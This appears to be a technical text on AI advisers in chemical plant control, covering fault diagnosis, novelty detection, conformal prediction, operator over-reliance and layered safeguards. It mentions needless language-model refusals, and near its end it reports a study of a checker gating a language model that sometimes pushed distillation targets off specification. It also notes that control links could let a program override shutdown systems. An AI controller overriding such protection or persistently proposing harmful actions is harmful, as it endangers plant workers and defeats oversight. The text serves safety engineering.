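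Suppose the reaction should release 100 kW at the current feed rate. Cooling water flows at 2 kg a second and takes up 4.2 kJ per kilogram for each degree it warms. Normally the water warms by 12 °C and removes 2 × 4.2 × 12, or about 100 kW. With the stirrer stopped, the water warms by only 4 °C and removes about 34 kW. The other 66 kW stays in the vessel. If the contents need 5,000 kJ to warm by one degree, they warm by 66 ÷ 5,000 = 0.013 °C a second, or 0.8 °C a minute. This rate matches the temperature reading, so the sensor is probably working.

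This check needs two more thermometers, on the water inlet and outlet, but it does not need to mention the stirrer, and it would also reveal scale. *A Diagnostic and Control Expert System Based On a Plant Model* describes a system based on the same principle. The system used rules of thumb for familiar situations. For "unforeseen abnormal situations", it derived new control rules from a model of the plant and verified them against another model of how the plant changes over time.

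Models also have gaps. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, considered diagnosis from a model a solved problem for simple devices whose state does not change. Difficulties arose with complex or changing devices, and with components that failed in ways the program did not hypothesise. A program whose only hypotheses were "bad sensor", "lost coolant" and "scale" would detect the missing 66 kW and attribute it to scale. It would rightly stop the feed, but it would not warn anyone about restarting the stirrer.

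Adding every possible cause does not solve the problem. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that any simplifying assumption risks leaving something out, but too few assumptions make the diagnosis indiscriminate. Davis and Hamscher (1988), in *Model-Based Reasoning*, concluded that researchers knew how to reason from a model but not how to choose the right one.

A model also does not have to run during the upset. McDowell and Davis (1991), in *Integrating Deep Reasoning and Compiled Reasoning for the Resolution of Interacting Malfunctions*, argued from work on chemical plants that robustness does not depend on whether engineers have turned the knowledge into rules beforehand. The reactor example supports their argument. "If the water removes less than half the expected heat, stop the feed" is an ordinary rule, and it covers any cause of poor cooling, including ones nobody has thought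 of.

When specialist knowledge fails, people fall back on general facts, common sense and analogies with other fields. An operator who had never heard of this reactor might still know that unstirred soup burns at the bottom while the top is cool. As a more general solution, Lenat and colleagues set out to give a program, CYC, the same resources over a decade. Lenat (1995) recalled that the project began in 1984 with "little chance of success", because writing down common sense meant representing time, space, substances, causality and much else. Even a complete CYC connected to this reactor would have had no reading from the stirrer, so at best it could have prompted somebody to go and look.

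Holland's answer was to let a program learn its own rules. In the version that Bull and Kovacs describe, a rule's condition is a string of 1s, 0s and wildcards (#), and matching rules bid for control:

bid = constant × specificity × fitness

Specificity is the share of a rule's condition that is not wildcards (#), and fitness reflects past rewards. Suppose the three characters of a condition stand for high temperature, normal flow and a fast rise. The general rule "1##: stop" has a specificity of 1/3 and a fitness of 100. The exception "11#: continue" has a specificity of 2/3 and a fitness of 80. Multiplying specificity, fitness and a constant of 0.1 gives the exception a bid of 5.3 and the general rule a bid of 3.3, so the exception wins. The system then subtracts the bid from the exception's fitness and restores it only if the result is good.

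If the stirrer is broken, the exception loses 6.7 per cent of its fitness each time it wins, and the general rule outbids it after seven bad decisions. Overheating seven vessels to correct one rule is unacceptable in a plant. A simulator could supply the failures without overheating real vessels, but only if it included a stirrer that could stop. According to *Adaptive Computation*, Holland argued that competition among rules was a graceful way to handle "perpetual novelty", and other researchers applied the method to controlling gas pipelines. The method is better suited to gradual change, where mistakes are tolerable, than to a rare and violent failure.

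### The same problem in learned models

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a learned model was trained on and the data it receives in service. For example, a fault-diagnosis model might be trained on the reactor's records to choose between "bad sensor", "lost coolant" and "normal". A new operating mode, such as a faster feed, could make healthy batches resemble faulty ones. A worn sensor would shift every reading slightly. A fault missing from those records, such as the stopped stirrer, would fit none of the three labels.

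Many such models calculate a score for each label and convert the scores into percentages that must add up to 100. If the scores are 4 for "bad sensor", 1 for "lost coolant" and 0 for "normal", the usual conversion gives:

e⁴ ÷ (e⁴ + e¹ + e⁰) = 54.6 ÷ 58.3 = 94 per cent

The display would then show "bad sensor, 94 per cent" for a broken stirrer. That figure only compares the three labels, so it cannot show that all three are wrong. It can rise as inputs move further from the training data. In a network built from straight-line units like the one in the earlier proof, scores far outside the data tend to grow in proportion to the distance. If the scores double to 8, 2 and 0, the figure becomes 99.7 per cent.

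A company can measure how much accuracy a model loses on an unfamiliar product by leaving one product out of training and testing the model on it. Shuffling all the records together before dividing them hides this loss, because every product then appears in both the training and the test data. Suppose the model is right 98 per cent of the time on shuffled records but 80 per cent on a product left out of training, a tenfold rise in its error rate. If a new product then makes up 5 per cent of output, overall accuracy falls only to 97.1 per cent (0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 80), a drop that would be hard to notice in a monthly average. The same test works for faults and sensors, although leaving out known faults one at a time cannot show how the model will treat a fault that nobody has recorded.

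### Detecting unfamiliar readings

A novelty detector compares new readings with past ones and raises an alarm when they differ too much, without needing to identify the fault. For the reactor, engineers might use the vessel's temperature and how much the cooling water warms. Suppose that in past batches the temperature averaged 70 °C with a standard deviation (the typical spread) of 8 °C, and the warming averaged 12 °C with a standard deviation of 4 °C.

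With the stirrer stopped, the readings are 86 °C and 4 °C. One is two standard deviations above average and the other two below, so neither is remarkable alone. But the two normally rise together, because a hotter vessel passes more heat to the water. If their correlation is 0.8, engineers can measure how unusual the combination is with a squared distance:

*D*² = (*x*² − 2 × 0.8 × *xy* + *y*²) ÷ (1 − 0.8²)

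Here *x* and *y* are the two readings, measured in standard deviations from their averages. *D*² is 4.4 for a healthy hot batch, with both readings at +2, and 40 for the stopped stirrer, with readings of +2 and −2. If past readings follow a bell-shaped distribution, only 1 pair in 100 has a *D*² above 9.2, so the detector would easily flag the stopped stirrer.

At one reading a minute, an alarm threshold of 9.2 gives about 14 false alarms a day. Raising it to 23 cuts this to about one every ten weeks and still flags the stirrer case. Real plant data rarely follow a bell curve that far from the average, so engineers should set the threshold from a long run of healthy records instead of the formula.

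A detector depends on its inputs, and with only the vessel temperature and water flow it would detect nothing unusual here. It flags unfamiliar conditions whether or not they are dangerous, so it may raise an alarm over a harmless change of supplier and miss a familiar kind of overheating. Retraining can also hide a gradual fault. If a sensor drifts down by 0.5 °C a month and engineers refit the detector every month, each change is too small to notice. After two years the sensor reads 12 °C low, so a vessel at 95 °C appears as 83 °C, and the detector classifies the drifted readings as normal.

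### Conformal prediction

A novelty detector flags unusual inputs, whereas conformal prediction attaches a calibrated range to a model's output. For example, if a learned model forecasts the vessel's temperature ten minutes ahead, engineers might want a range that contains the true value 90 per cent of the time.

1. They train the model on some batches and set aside 99 others, taking one forecast from each.
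2. They record how far each of the 99 forecasts was from the true temperature.
3. They sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 3 °C.
4. For a new batch, they add and subtract 3 °C. A forecast of 89 °C becomes a range from 86 to 92 °C.

In general, with *n* calibration cases and an allowed miss rate α, the position is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the guarantee is:

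probability that the range contains the true value ≥ 1 − α

If the new batch is exchangeable with the 99 old ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1 to 100. It therefore has at least a 90 per cent chance of falling in the first 90 places. This holds even if the model is poor, though the range will then be wide.

The guarantee requires many calibration cases at the level the reactor needs. For a miss rate of 0.0002, the company needs at least 4,999. With fewer, the required position is beyond the end of the list, and the method can only return an unlimited range.

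The 90 per cent coverage is also an average over all batches. If 5 per cent of batches are dangerous, the range could miss the true temperature in all of them and still reach 90 per cent overall by covering 94.7 per cent of the rest. Engineers can calibrate dangerous batches separately if they have enough of them.

Plants violate the assumption of exchangeability. Successive readings from one batch are not exchangeable, and neither are batches run before and after the catalyst is changed, a sensor wears or scale builds up. Suppose the original errors were bell-shaped around zero, and scale then makes the vessel 3 °C hotter than forecast on average. The range now contains the true temperature only about half the time, and when it misses, the vessel is nearly always hotter than the range.

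The true temperature arrives ten minutes after each forecast, so engineers can check whether the guarantee still holds. If it does, they should see about two misses in 20 independent forecasts, and would see seven or more only 0.2 per cent of the time. If coverage had fallen to half, they would see seven or more 94 per cent of the time. Collecting 20 such forecasts takes more than three hours. This is fast enough to detect scale, but too slow for a broken stirrer, because the vessel then reaches its trip in 11 minutes.

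For diagnosis, the method returns a set of labels instead of a range. If calibration sets the threshold for keeping a label at 10 per cent, the method returns only one label for the stirrer case, "bad sensor", at 94 per cent. An engineer would naturally read a single label as a sign of certainty, but the guarantee does not cover faults that have no label.

### Getting a language model to decline

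All these methods are useful only if the system responds safely when it recognises an unfamiliar case. The hazard study found that showing a blank screen is not safe. Engineers can instead program a rule-based or learned adviser to answer unfamiliar readings with an instruction such as "stop the feed and check the vessel".

A language model can write a fluent answer whether or not it has any basis for one, and common ways of marking tests reward guessing. If a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score nothing, a guess with a 30 per cent chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average, while declining scores none. Training a model to score higher on such tests would teach it to guess. If a wrong answer instead loses nine points, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90 per cent confident. Raising that threshold to the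 reactor's 99.98 per cent would require a deduction of 4,999 points.

Companies can test this directly on plant documents. Testers take 200 questions that the documents answer and another 200 whose answers they have removed from the collection. Suppose the assistant declines 180 of the unanswerable questions and 15 of the answerable ones. That seems good, but if only 2 per cent of real questions are unanswerable, 10,000 questions produce 20 invented answers and 735 needless refusals. Four in five refusals would then be mistaken, which would give operators a reason to stop heeding them. (The next section covers what they do with a confident wrong answer.)

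Another technique is to ask the model the same question several times and decline to answer if the responses disagree. This catches guesses that vary from run to run but misses errors that the model repeats. METR's results for GPT-5, described earlier, suggest that such errors are common on hard tasks.

### Whether broader knowledge makes failures easier to foresee

Defenders of general models can fairly reply that these models have largely solved the problem behind much of this history. A current language model asked about cholera will normally put fluids first. One asked why a reactor is hot despite normal coolant flow is likely to mention the stirrer, which makes it a real improvement on R2. Nobody had to write these facts as rules. Lenat and colleagues thought in 1985 that machine learning could not scale up without a large base of real-world knowledge, and training on enormous amounts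 of text has supplied much of that base.

A system that makes fewer errors can still leave more of them unguarded if engineers foresee a smaller share of them. As an invented example, suppose a rule-based adviser is wrong in 3 per cent of dangerous situations, and engineers foresee and guard against nine-tenths of those errors. That leaves unguarded errors in 0.3 per cent of dangerous situations. If a language model is wrong in only 1 per cent, but engineers foresee and guard against only a third of those errors, 0.67 per cent remain, more than twice as many.

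That share should be high for a small rule base. A chemist who reads R2 and asks what else could heat a vessel with normal coolant flow might think of the stirrer within minutes. A language model has no such written rule to question. It can also fail on routine cases. For example, it may handle a broken stirrer correctly and then misread a routine limit in a badly scanned table. Rewording the input or adding an irrelevant sentence may also change its answer.

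But large rule bases could also be hard to predict. Rushby warned that very similar inputs could produce wildly different outputs, and that the engine's choice between competing rules might depend on irrelevant material elsewhere in the knowledge base. Nobody could have foreseen every failure of the 10,000-rule adviser at Paks by reading its rules. A language model may well be no harder to predict than such a system, and it will cover far more cases.

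For the example reactor, the company can use the model's broad knowledge without depending on the model during an upset. Engineers can give it R2 and ask it to list every circumstance in which the flow would be normal and the high temperature real. If the list includes the stirrer, they can add the power measurement and the heat-balance rule, then test both by stopping the stirrer in a vessel full of warm water.

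## Keeping operators from following wrong advice

The company has added the stirrer to the reactor adviser's rules, but the rules may have other gaps. The operator is the first person who could notice the adviser's next mistake. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, call keeping a person "in the loop" the typical "safety valve" for brittle systems. Some of the best evidence on how well this works comes from airline pilots and hospital laboratories, so applying it to plant operators requires some caution.

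### Alarm floods

One failure on a large plant can set off hundreds of alarms, because the pumps, pipes and vessels it affects have their own. If 300 alarms arrive in ten minutes, the operator has two seconds for each. Pearson reported in 1992 that an "alarm avalanche" during an emergency had overloaded operators at a British refinery. They lost control of the plant, and fires and explosions followed. Pearson also cited a Norwegian analysis of alarms and shutdowns in the North Sea, which found that mistaken ideas about the state of the plant were a major cause of incidents.

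The 1998 IAEA volume warns that operators have too little to do while a process runs normally, then get more information than anyone can use when something unexpected happens. Expert systems were supposed to reduce operators' mental load and keep them aware of what the plant was doing.

An adviser can replace 300 alarms with a one-line diagnosis, but an operator needs those alarms to judge whether the diagnosis is right. If the stirrer breaks and the adviser diagnoses a faulty temperature sensor, the alarm for low stirrer power doesn't fit that diagnosis. A display that hides this alarm as a minor detail removes the operator's evidence of the error. It would be safer to show each diagnosis with a list of the alarms it does not explain. In 1992 Pearson thought the promise of expert help in emergencies had "yet to be fully realised".

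### How operators come to depend on an adviser

Operators over-rely on a system when they follow its wrong output, or fail to act because it gave no warning, even though the available evidence would have shown the error. For example, an operator over-relies if they continue the feed because the adviser recommends it, while a thermometer on the water outlet shows that little heat is leaving the vessel.

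An adviser can also mislead operators by showing no warning when one is needed, for example because a temperature reading has frozen. An operator who used to check the vessel's own gauge every half hour may have stopped because the adviser had always given a warning when it mattered. A trial that counts only responses to recommendations would not detect this problem.

Operators also lose practice when the adviser makes the diagnoses for them. Suppose the reactor has ten dangerous situations a year, shared equally among five crews. Each crew used to diagnose two a year and now diagnoses none. Woods (1985), in *Cognitive Technologies*, asked how people could stay skilled enough to recognise a machine's wrong answer when the machine does the work that taught them to recognise it.

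Sometimes an operator follows wrong advice because there is no time to check it, or nothing to check it against. This does not count as over-reliance, because no available evidence would have shown the error. Training and warnings can't solve this problem, so the company has to provide another reading or more time.

Woods, then at the research centre of the engineering company Westinghouse, traced several of these problems to a common design in which the machine asks for data, the user types them in, and the machine displays a solution for the user to accept or reject. The user is responsible for the result but may have little real authority to disagree. If the penalty for wrongly overruling the computer is high, the user may never overrule it. Other users may protect themselves by finding reasons to reject everything.

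Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians who diagnosed equipment faults with an expert system that used them mainly to gather data. When conditions fell outside the system's competence or its instructions left out necessary details, the technicians had to rely on their own knowledge of the equipment, which the design assumed they would not need. The task was closer to plant work than the experiments on pilots and blood typing, but it was maintenance rather than control of a running process.

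### Thirty pilots and a bad route

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, measured what happens when a computer's suggestion is poor. Thirty airline pilots, with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying, changed the routes of simulated flights to avoid storms. The researchers assigned ten pilots at random to each of three designs:

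- Sketching: the pilot drew a route, and the computer calculated the fuel, arrival time and best altitudes.
- On request: the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and rain and have the computer find the shortest route within them.
- Automatic: the pilot had both tools, and the computer also displayed a suggested route at the start.

All the pilots worked through the same four cases. In one, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, the computer's northern route was good. Headwinds made the southern routes take about eight minutes longer and use about 3 per cent more fuel. In another, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer suggested an eastern route between two severe thunderstorms. It had treated the weather forecast as certain, although summer storms in Texas are notoriously changeable and the two could have merged.

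| Design | Chose a slower southern route to Joliet | Chose the poor eastern route to San Antonio |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| On request | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The aid helped when its route was good and probably did harm when its route was poor. The benefit on the way to Joliet was statistically significant. The harm on the way to San Antonio is less certain, because a difference as large as four against one would arise by chance about 15 per cent of the time if the two designs were equally good. But accepting the eastern route was a more serious mistake than sketching a southern one, because it risked flying into a storm rather than arriving late.

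Layton and colleagues reject the explanation that the four pilots accepted the computer's route without thinking. Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic design examined more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of those who sketched routes and three of those who had routes on request. Several pilots with the automatic design considered a western route, found moderate turbulence forecast for the last third of the flight, and rejected it. They then fell back on the eastern route without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route.

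An operator at the reactor could make the same mistake. They might consider whether the vessel is really overheating, reject the idea because coolant flow is normal, and accept "sensor suspect" without asking what evidence supports it. Telling them not to trust the computer blindly would not help much, because they did consider an alternative. They need to apply the same test to both explanations.

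Layton and colleagues found no apparent relationship between a pilot's experience and performance, but all the pilots were experienced, so the study shows little about how a beginner would do. One pilot with the sketching design also chose the eastern route without any suggestion, by picking each leg of the flight separately, so some of the errors people make with an aid are ones they would have made anyway.

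### Keeping the person in control

Nuclear organisations wanted operators to do more than approve the computer's answers. *Expert systems and nuclear safety*, which dates from the start of the research programme that led to SAIC's guidelines, gives the example of a procedure tracker. This program follows an emergency procedure and takes over much of the tedious monitoring. Engineers could verify it against the paper procedure, but to validate it they needed tests with users to establish that the person kept the "locus of control".

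A simulator is the obvious place for such tests, but the scenarios have to include mistakes by the program. If the tracker is always right, a crew in control of the procedure gets the same score as a crew that only confirms each step. If the tracker instead marks step 12 as complete while a valve is still open, the crew in control notices before starting step 13 and the other crew goes on.

The IAEA's specialists wanted designers to give computers the tasks that involve large amounts of data or need great accuracy, and to leave people the tasks that require flexibility and judgement, especially in extreme accidents. They used a classification by the Danish researcher Jens Rasmussen, which distinguishes practised routines, following rules, and reasoning from knowledge when no rule fits. This plan leaves operators with the third and hardest kind of work, possibly after years in which a computer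 has done the easier diagnoses that would have kept them in practice.

The specialists also recommended studying how operators work before designing an aid, including the informal methods that aren't in any written procedure. At the reactor, an experienced operator might feel the outlet pipe to check whether the water is warm. Designers who didn't know about this check could build an adviser that prevents it by keeping operators at the screen.

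### Simulated control rooms in 2024 and 2025

Recent studies have tested machine-learning aids on simulated chemical plants. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) compared two groups using a simulator of formaldehyde production. One group followed procedures on a screen. The other also had a suggestion box, which displayed a short version of the procedure and the root cause of a predicted failure before any alarm sounded.

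The early warning gives operators more time to act, but they have the least evidence to check it against then, because most readings still look normal before the alarm. If the suggestion box shows the wrong cause, an operator who acts at once may disturb a healthy part of the plant. Waiting for the alarm would provide more evidence but use up the extra time. A display could reduce this problem by showing which reading should change next if the prediction is right.

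*Managing the unexpected* (2025) divided participants into four groups of 23, with different levels of support. The first group had no alarm rationalisation (pruning and ranking of alarms), and the fourth had AI decision support. The participants were mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with some staff who knew the process, and their average age was 25. Students are a reasonable choice for comparing two screens, but testing them can't show how ten years of mostly good advice affects an operator's habits.

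The researchers assessed performance, workload and decision-making, and all three measures need careful interpretation. Workload may fall because the aid has removed tedious work or because people have stopped checking the aid, and a faster response is an improvement only if the action is right.

Average accuracy can mislead in the same way. Suppose operators without an aid handle 80 per cent of situations correctly. With the aid, they handle 95 per cent correctly when it is right and only 40 per cent when it is wrong. If the aid is right 19 times in 20, their average rises to about 92 per cent (0.95 × 95 + 0.05 × 40), but when it is wrong they are half as likely to respond correctly as they were without it. Engineers need both results separately for a hazard analysis, so they need to test operators in enough scenarios where the aid is wrong.

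An operator can argue with a language-model assistant, so a trial of one should record, as a third result, whether operators who begin with the right diagnosis give it up after a few exchanges. Each operator will phrase the question differently and may get different advice, so the researchers also have to record what appeared on each screen.

### When an explanation makes matters worse

Nicholls, in *Book reviews*, doubted that users would recognise a wrong answer if they could see the reasons for it, as designers often hope. He was reviewing a 1989 report on the risks of knowledge-based systems. He thought few users could evaluate a chain of reasoning, so displaying it would only make the system look more correct. He also thought that a natural, human style made wrong answers more plausible. This was a reviewer's opinion, not an experimental result, but the reactor shows how it could happen.

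If the stirrer has stopped, the adviser's original rules could produce this explanation: "The temperature is high and the coolant flow is normal, so the temperature sensor is suspect." The operator can confirm both readings and still accept a wrong conclusion, because the explanation omits R2's assumption that the stirrer is turning.

A more useful explanation includes what would prove the diagnosis wrong: "This assumes that the stirrer is turning and the jacket is clean. If so, the cooling water should warm by about 12 °C." If the outlet thermometer shows a rise of only 4 °C, the operator can reject the diagnosis without working through any rules.

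Commercial pressure may discourage good explanations. Woods had met developers who worried that displaying the rules behind each answer would help competitors copy the product. A language model has no such rules to display. It can write a plausible reason for "continue" or "stop", but that reason may not describe how it reached its answer. Its explanations are therefore most useful when they direct the operator to a measurement.

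### Why people check a reliable adviser less

Woods proposed modelling the user as a detector of wrong answers, with two properties. Sensitivity is how well the user can tell right answers from wrong ones, and the criterion is how suspicious an answer must look before the user rejects it.

Suppose an operator judges how odd each "continue the feed" message looks. Correct messages score 0 on average and wrong ones score 2, and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. Following a wrong message costs 100 times as much as needlessly stopping a good batch. If *w* is the share of messages that are wrong, the total cost is lowest when the operator rejects every message that scores above:

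1 + ½ ln((1 − *w*) ÷ 100*w*)

| Share of messages that are wrong | Rejection threshold | Wrong messages caught | Good batches stopped | Wrong messages followed, per 10,000 messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | −0.2 | 99% | 58% | 14 |
| 1 in 100 | 1.0 | 84% | 16% | 16 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.2 | 44% | 1.6% | 6 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% | 0.9 |

A sensible operator checks a reliable adviser less, because most suspicions about it are false alarms. Improving the adviser from one wrong message in 10 to one in 100 saves many good batches but does not reduce the number of wrong messages the operator follows. An adviser that is a thousand times more reliable reduces that number only about fifteenfold. Real operators don't calculate thresholds, but years of good advice would also lead them to check less.

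This affects the reactor's target, which the company calculated by multiplying the chance of wrong advice by a fixed share of wrong answers that operators miss. The two numbers are not independent. If engineers measure what share of errors operators catch with a poor prototype and then improve the adviser, they can't keep using that figure.

Urging operators to be careful changes only the threshold. In the third row, lowering it from 2.2 to 1.0 would catch 84 per cent of wrong messages instead of 44 per cent, but operators would also stop 16 per cent of good batches, and production managers would soon object. Better evidence can improve both rates. If a second reading raises the average score of wrong messages from 2 to 4, the best threshold catches 92 per cent of them and stops only 0.5 per cent of good batches.

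### Remedies at the reactor

An independent reading is the best place to start. The company could require the operator to record how much the cooling water has warmed before the display shows any recommendation to continue the feed, because someone who has already read "sensor suspect" may look for reasons to agree. "Stop the feed" should need no confirmation, because delaying a necessary stop could destroy the vessel, which is worse than losing a batch to an unnecessary one.

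The check has to fit the time available. If the vessel is three minutes from its trip, an operator who needs two minutes to find and record a reading has one minute left to act. Above a certain rate of rise, the adviser should recommend only stopping.

Another remedy is for the computer to criticise the user's solution instead of offering its own. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) tested this on medical technologists who were identifying antibodies in blood, a task that helps hospitals find compatible blood for transfusions. One group worked with an expert system that critiqued their work, and the other had no decision support. Across four cases, the group with the critic misdiagnosed significantly less often, and the probability of so large a difference arising by chance was less than 1 in 200,000.

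That result is strong evidence that the critic helped, but the probability does not measure how large the benefit was. The comparison group had no aid, so the experiment also can't show that criticism is better than a ready answer. The pilots provide a little evidence on that point, since those who sketched their own routes were the least likely to choose the dangerous one.

At the reactor, the operator would enter "continue the feed, sensor faulty", and the critic might reply, "The cooling water is removing only a third of the expected heat. A sensor fault would not cause this." The operator has to form a diagnosis first and so stays in practice. But entering a diagnosis takes time, and an operator may treat the critic's silence as approval even when its knowledge base doesn't cover the relevant equipment, such as the stirrer.

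Woods thought a good adviser would be more like an experienced colleague, answering questions such as "what would happen if I did this?" and warning about side effects and missing preconditions. He based this partly on studies of people who sought help with computers. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the expert took control, asked for specific facts and announced a solution, which often solved only part of the user's real problem. A language model could hold the kind of conversation Woods wanted more easily than any program of 1985, but it would need a reliable model of the reactor to calculate answers that were safe to use.

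Displaying the adviser's limits also helps, provided the display doesn't reduce them to a percentage. Woods pointed out that many systems calculated confidence in ways that justified only a ranking, then displayed numbers that looked like exact measurements. Even a correct percentage leaves out the consequences. For example, there may be a 90 per cent chance of a bad sensor and a 10 per cent chance of real overheating. If wrongly continuing causes a loss of 100 units and needlessly stopping causes a loss of 1, the expected loss is 10 for continuing and 0.9 for stopping, so the display should recommend stopping even though a bad sensor is more likely.

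Training has to show operators the failures they will almost never see at work. A crew that meets two dangerous situations a year will meet 60 in 30 years. If the adviser is wrong in one of every 5,000 such situations, the crew has about a 1.2 per cent chance of ever seeing it fail. In a simulator, trainers can stop the stirrer, freeze a reading and leave the screen blank during an upset. They should mix these exercises with others in which the adviser is right, or operators will learn to reject any advice they get in training.

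### The cost of ignoring good advice

The blood-typing critic and the flight to Joliet suggest that aids can prevent more errors than they cause, so a company that makes its operators distrust everything on the screen could end up with more accidents.

Suppose operators working alone fail to act correctly in 10 per cent of dangerous situations, HSE's typical figure for a well-designed system, while the adviser is wrong in 1 per cent. If the operators always follow the adviser, they fail in 1 per cent of situations. If they ignore half of its advice at random and use their own judgement instead, they fail in 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5 per cent. If they catch half of its errors and follow all its good advice, they fail in 0.5 per cent. On these figures, ignoring advice at random adds nine times as many failures as careful checking prevents.

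The comparison depends on the adviser being better than the operators, so the company has to establish that first. If the adviser were wrong in 20 per cent of dangerous situations, following it would double the number of failures. The adviser may also be better than the operators on common upsets and worse on rare ones, as it was with the stirrer. The company should then tell operators which upsets the adviser handles better, instead of asking them to trust it more or less in general.

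Woods cited analyses by Sorkin and Robinson of a person and a machine deciding one after the other. The pair could perform worse than the machine alone, and the value of the machine's evidence fell quickly if the machine was biased towards one answer. An adviser that reports a suspect sensor too readily has such a bias. If operators learn that the "sensor suspect" message is usually wrong, they may ignore it even when the sensor has failed.

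### How much credit to give the operator

A hazard analysis should assume that operators will catch none of the wrong advice unless the company has tested its own operators. The published experiments do not justify assuming a higher rate. Six of the ten pilots with the automatic design avoided the poor route, but a sample this small shows with 95 per cent confidence only that at least about 30 per cent of such pilots would do so. The pilots were also flying simulated aircraft, not running a chemical plant.

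The company can run its own trial of operators, using the formula from the adviser's tests. Each operator gets one unannounced piece of wrong advice during a simulator session. A claim that operators catch 90 per cent of such errors needs 29 successes without a miss, and a claim of 99 per cent needs 299. If a plant has 20 operators and all of them catch the error, the result supports a claim of 86 per cent, and one miss lowers that to 78 per cent. Testing the same people again adds little, because they now expect wrong advice.

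Even a perfect trial result covers only one kind of error. Operators who catch a wrong diagnosis when the stirrer stops might still miss a re-ranged transmitter. People are also more alert when they know they are in a simulator, so they probably catch a smaller share of errors on a real night shift. Trials should continue after the adviser goes into use because operators' habits change.

| Situation at the reactor | Largest credit for the operator |
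|---|---|
| The operator has only the reading that misled the adviser | None |
| Checking takes longer than the vessel takes to reach its trip | None |
| The adviser gives no warning, and no other alarm or routine check exists | None |
| An independent reading and enough time, but no trial | None |
| The same, after a trial in which all 20 operators caught this kind of error | 86%, for this kind of error only |

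Claiming no credit for operators catching wrong advice, instead of the 50 per cent that the company first assumed, halves the allowed chance of wrong advice and so doubles the number of failure-free tests, to about 30,000. With a simulator and an automatic test oracle, the extra tests may well be cheaper than a trial that takes every operator off shift. The company should still provide the outlet thermometer and the training, since they may prevent an accident even if the company claims no credit for them.

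## Limiting the harm a wrong answer can do

If the company claims no credit for operators catching wrong advice, something else has to keep that advice from damaging the reactor. The example reactor already has its trip for this. Robertson argued in a journal editorial that whether an expert system creates a safety problem depends on the context in which people use it. The reactor will need more protection if the company replaces the adviser with a controller that sets the feed rate itself.

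### Safeguards in order of strength

The table starts with the safeguard that depends least on the program being right.

| Safeguard | At the reactor | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Independent protection that does not use the program's output | The trip shuts off the feed at 95 °C | A hazard it does not measure, such as toxic gas at 60 °C |
| Hard limits on permitted actions | The control system refuses any feed rate above a fixed maximum | A harmful action within the limits |
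| A simple checker on each output | A separate program rejects "continue the feed" when the cooling water removes too little heat | An error in the checker's own readings |
| A safe fallback | The feed stops when the checker rejects an action or the program crashes | A failure that nothing detects |
| Human approval | An operator confirms each change | An error the operator has no time or evidence to find |

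A hard limit often gives more time to respond without removing the hazard. At the usual feed rate the reaction releases 100 kW, and with a broken stirrer the cooling water removes only 34 kW. If a faulty controller doubled the feed and the heat release rose with it at once, the vessel would warm by 2 °C a minute and reach its trip temperature from 86 °C in four and a half minutes. If the control system capped the feed at 120 per cent of the usual rate, it would take nearly nine minutes.

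The fallback has to work even when the program fails, so a separate timer should start it if the program stops responding. The handover itself can also cause sudden changes. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) lists eight safety mechanisms for the cooling system of Google's data centres, including a smooth transfer to prevent such changes when conventional rules take over from the learned controller. At the reactor, stopping the feed suddenly is safe, but the fallback must keep the cooling water running because the vessel still contains unreacted chemical.

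### What a shared fault does to the numbers

Suppose the adviser gives wrong advice in 1 dangerous situation in 100, and the trip fails in 1 in 100. If the two failures are independent, both occur in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of situations, or 1 in 10,000. Now add a sensor fault with probability 0.001 that misleads the adviser and disables the trip together:

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.0001 ≈ 0.0011

Both protections now fail in about 11 situations in 10,000, and the shared fault causes ten of those. Making the trip ten times more reliable would reduce the total by only 8 per cent, while halving the probability of the shared fault would reduce it by 45 per cent.

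Separate sensors are not necessarily independent. A technician might calibrate both against the same faulty thermometer. Valves can also share a cause of failure. Pearson describes a drilling rig in the North Sea that nearly sank in 1986 because a filter was missing and particles in the hydraulic system kept control valves from closing correctly. If the reactor's feed valve and its trip valve use the same hydraulic supply, dirt could hold both open.

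Software links are harder to spot on a drawing. Pearson noted that data links between control and shutdown systems let operators see the shutdown system's status on their ordinary screens, but that some also let operators override the shutdown system. Any program with access to those screens might then override it too. The company can avoid this by using a link that carries data only from the shutdown system to the control system.

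### Checking each action before it reaches the plant

Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, tested a checker on a simulated distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Every five minutes a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, proposed purity targets for the two products, and a conventional controller adjusted the flows to reach them. The checker simulated the next 30 minutes under the proposed targets, starting from a copy of the column's state, and tested the result against nine limits on purity, liquid levels and flows. If a proposal broke a limit, the checker substituted the last targets it had accepted and recorded the size of the violation.

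The language model sometimes proposed targets far from the required purity and kept them there. Under one set of operating conditions, the checker cut the worst accumulated error from 11.46 to 0.77 but did not bring the column back to the required purity. The behaviour appeared in six of ten runs, and adding one line to the model's instructions stopped it in all ten. The checker also tended to miss when the targets began to move away from the required purity, because it assessed each proposal separately and the early ones broke no limit within 30 minutes.

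Badly placed limits caused most of the checker's 590 interventions. In 534 of them, the required purity lay exactly on a safety limit, so even a good proposal could fail. The checker also corrected 318 harmful proposals, many of which were presumably among the 534. At a real plant, operators might well switch off a checker that kept blocking normal production. The purity specification and the safety limits therefore need a margin between them.

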